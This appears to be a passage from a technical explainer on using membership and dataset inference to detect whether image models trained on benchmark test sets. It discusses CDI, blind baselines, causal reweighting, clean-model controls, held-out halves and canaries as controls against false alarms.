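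A second experiment used only the network's confidence to tell which of two collections a batch of images came from. About 500 images were enough to distinguish ImageNet's training images from its validation images, and 10 to 20 were enough to distinguish the training images from an unrelated photo collection. The network's confidence evidently depends much more on where a picture comes from than on whether the network trained on it.

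### CDI: pooling many membership scores

The 2018 test uses one number per image. *Dataset Inference* (2021) combined several numbers per image and reported that as few as 50 images were enough to detect, with over 99% confidence, that someone had stolen an image classifier or its training data. The method tests whether a model used all of a set or none of it, and Tong and colleagues found its results erratic when a model had used only part. For example, it might give a positive result at 50% use but not at 60%.

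Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2025), in *CDI*, adapted the idea to image-generating diffusion models. On large models of this kind, the four existing single-image tests they tried found on average only 1.0% to 2.2% of the members at an FPR of 1%. CDI pools such scores as follows:

1. Collect the published images under suspicion and an equal number of unpublished images from the same source.
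2. Compute a list of features for each image. These include the existing membership scores, the model's loss at ten noise levels, and how far a small optimised change to the noisy image can lower that loss. A further feature uses gradients. It finds the 20% of values in the model's internal version of the image that affect the loss most, replaces them with noise, and measures how well the model restores them.
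3. Train a logistic regression on four fifths of the images to tell the two groups apart, and score the remaining fifth. Repeat until every image has a score.
4. Test whether the published images score higher on average, using a one-sided Welch's t-test (a comparison of two means that allows for unequal variances). A p-value below 0.01 counts as proof of use.

With 1,000 suspect images and a 1% false-alarm rate, CDI's detection rate was 25% for the weakest of eight models, between 63% and 94% for four others, and 100% for the other three. Judging the set by its single highest score instead gave detection rates between 0% and 33%. On the easiest model, 70 suspect images were enough. CDI could still detect use when more than half of the suspect images had not been in training, and on some models when 80% had not.

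Of the new features, the gradient feature contributed the most. For one high-resolution model, the new features together cut the number of images needed from 20,000 to 2,000. Without access to the weights, CDI needed about a third more images on average. Gradients therefore seem to help on diffusion models, although the comparison is between feature sets and may not carry over to classifiers.

To check for false alarms, Dubiński and colleagues put non-members in both groups. The average p-value was then between 0.38 and 0.40 for every model, far above 0.01, but an average doesn't show how often p falls below 0.01. Both groups also came from the same official test set, so the check doesn't cover the most likely cause of a false alarm, a difference between the published and unpublished images that is unrelated to training. The classifier in step 3 could pick up such a difference, because it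 is trained to find any difference between the groups.

### When the images alone separate the two groups

Every method so far depends on clean images that resemble the test images. Suppose the auditor measures an FPR of 20% on recent photographs, but the detector would flag 24% of the older test images even if none had leaked. The detector would then flag 2,400 images in a clean test set, and the auditor would estimate 10% leakage. The standard error of one percentage point doesn't account for this bias, and testing more images would reduce the standard error but not the bias.

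Even if the clean images match the test images perfectly, having only 1,000 of them leaves enough uncertainty about the FPR to raise the standard error of the estimated share to about three points. If the whole test set leaked, it has no clean images to use.

Evaluations of membership tests have often gone wrong in this way. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) separated members from non-members in eight published collections without querying any model, and beat the best published membership test on all eight. In WikiMIA, the members are encyclopedia pages on events from before 2017 and the non-members are from 2023 or later. A classifier that only counted words found 94.7% of the members at an FPR of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best membership test. The difference in dates may therefore explain much of the 0.96 AUC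 that gradient features reached on WikiMIA.

Matching the groups more carefully doesn't always solve the problem. The non-members in LAION-MI, a collection of captioned web images, came from a similar crawl with foreign-language captions. The captions were translated, and the non-members were narrowed to a subset that was hard to tell from the members on average. Das and colleagues still found 8.9% of the members at an FPR of 1% by looking for telltale words and characters in the captions, while the best test that used the model had found 2.5%. Two groups can look alike on average and still differ in their unusual examples, which determine the results at strict thresholds.

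Differences between the images themselves can also separate training from non-training data. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examined a collection used to test models that handle both images and text. It pairs 300 training photographs with 300 photographs taken from Flickr after training. A logistic regression on the images' embeddings separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.95, without using the model under test. The paper also introduced a collection with matched sources and dates, on which the same classifier reached only 0.52 to 0.58 and recent membership tests did about as well as guessing.

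Before trusting a verdict, an auditor can run the same check by training a classifier to tell the test set from the clean reference set using the images alone. If the classifier succeeds, a difference in membership scores could come from differences between the images rather than from membership. If it fails, the result is reassuring but not conclusive, because another classifier might find a difference this one missed.

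### What causal evaluation proposes

Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, treat the problem like a medical study, with training on an image as the treatment and the membership score as the outcome. They want to measure how much the treatment changes the score, and comparing members with non-members does this only if the two groups are otherwise alike.

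Retraining a model many times, with and without each image, amounts to a randomised trial. Training one model on a random selection of images is also a randomised trial, except that each image can affect the scores of the others through the shared model. Even and colleagues prove that this causes little error if no single image changes the trained model much. If the model is already trained and its images were not selected at random, the comparison is an observational study, and the auditor has to correct for differences between the groups.

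Their correction puts the blind classifier to use. The classifier estimates $\pi(x)$, the probability that an image with content $x$ belongs to the member group. Each non-member then counts with weight

$$\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)},$$

so the non-members that look most like members count most.

In their image experiment, 90% of the members were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 10% had added noise, while the non-members had the opposite mix. With groups of equal size, an ordinary non-member gets a weight of 9 and a noisy one a weight of 1/9. After weighting, the non-members have the same 90-to-10 mix as the members. Suppose a detector flags 30% of ordinary non-members and 5% of noisy ones. The unweighted FPR is 7.5%, but the weighted FPR is 27.5%.

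A test based on a ResNet's loss had a raw AUC of 0.72 and a corrected AUC of 0.63. With non-members drawn from the same mix as the members, the AUC was 0.65, so the correction removed roughly all of the bias and may have overcorrected slightly.

An auditor could adapt this by training the classifier to tell test images from reference images and weighting the reference images. The method needs overlap, meaning that every kind of image in the test set must also occur among the reference images. If the reference photographs are so recent that the classifier can always recognise them, none are suitable for weighting. If it can almost always recognise them, the estimate depends on a few images with very large weights. A reference image with $\pi(x) = 0.99$ counts 99 times as much as one with $\pi(x) = 0.5$. The Flickr collection is close to this case, with an AUC of 0.95. The classifier must also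 pick up every difference that affects the membership score, and nobody can fully verify that it does.

### Possible controls

For a benchmark that is already public, the obvious control is to collect new images by the original procedure, but it is hard to match the difficulty of the originals. Barz and Denzler's replacement images for CIFAR-100 were probably slightly harder to classify than the originals, and a loss-based detector would have falsely indicated leakage because of that difference.

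Generating the clean images avoids the search for new ones. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to make a variation of each suspect image and treats the variations as non-members. Generated images carry faint artefacts, so the method also passes the suspect images through the generator's encoder and decoder to give them the same artefacts. With 1,000 suspect images, the estimated share used in training was off by an average of 6 to 13 percentage points for four image models that build a picture piece by piece, and by 22 to 28 points for a diffusion model. Re-encoding hardly changed the errors for the first four and increased them for the diffusion model. The experiments left out the case where the model had used none of the images, so they don't show how often the method would accuse an innocent developer.

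Another control is a clean model, one that certainly never trained on the test set, perhaps because it was finished before the test set existed. Suppose the model under test flags 24% of the test images and 20% of the new ones, while a clean model flags 23% and 20%. Three of the four percentage points separating the test images from the new ones then probably come from the images themselves, and the estimated leak drops from 10% to 2.5%. This works only if both models respond to the images in the same way. In Vangala and colleagues' study, the leaked brain scans were harder than the rest for one clean model but not for the other. Tong and colleagues use a more careful version of this control, with reference models trained with and without the test images. It requires the budget to train those models and a rough knowledge of how the developer trained the original.

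*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that after-the-fact controls can never give convincing proof against a large commercial model. The relevant FPR is the probability that a model trained without the data would still be flagged, and an outsider cannot train such models. Rates measured on other clean images may be quite different. For example, an image might get a low loss in half of all models that never trained on it, while every other clean image gets a high one. The FPR measured on the others would be zero, even though the real FPR for that image is 50%.

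Anyone building a new benchmark can avoid most of this by collecting twice as many images as they need, publishing a random half, and keeping the other half secret. If a model was not trained on the benchmark, the scores for the two halves differ only by chance. The auditor can reshuffle the images between the halves many times and count how often the difference in scores is at least as large as the original difference. This gives a valid p-value without any assumption about the model.

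Zhang and colleagues object that publishing something can change what other people put on the web, so a model may learn about it without training on the original. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag examples that resemble training data but were not in the training set. Both problems, like near-duplicates in general, matter less for a benchmark than for a dispute over one photograph.

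The test set's builders can also plant a marked image, or canary, chosen at random from a set of equally plausible candidates, and publish only that one. If the auditor later ranks all the candidates by the model's loss and accuses the developer only when the canary is among the $k$ lowest, the false-positive rate is at most $k$ divided by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates and $k = 10$, that is 1%. *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (2024) argues that ordinary membership tests give no such guarantee, and *Data Taggants* (2025) develops a way to mark whole datasets before release. A canary that ranks in the middle is only weak evidence that the test set wasn't used, because the developer may have filtered out the canary and kept the rest.
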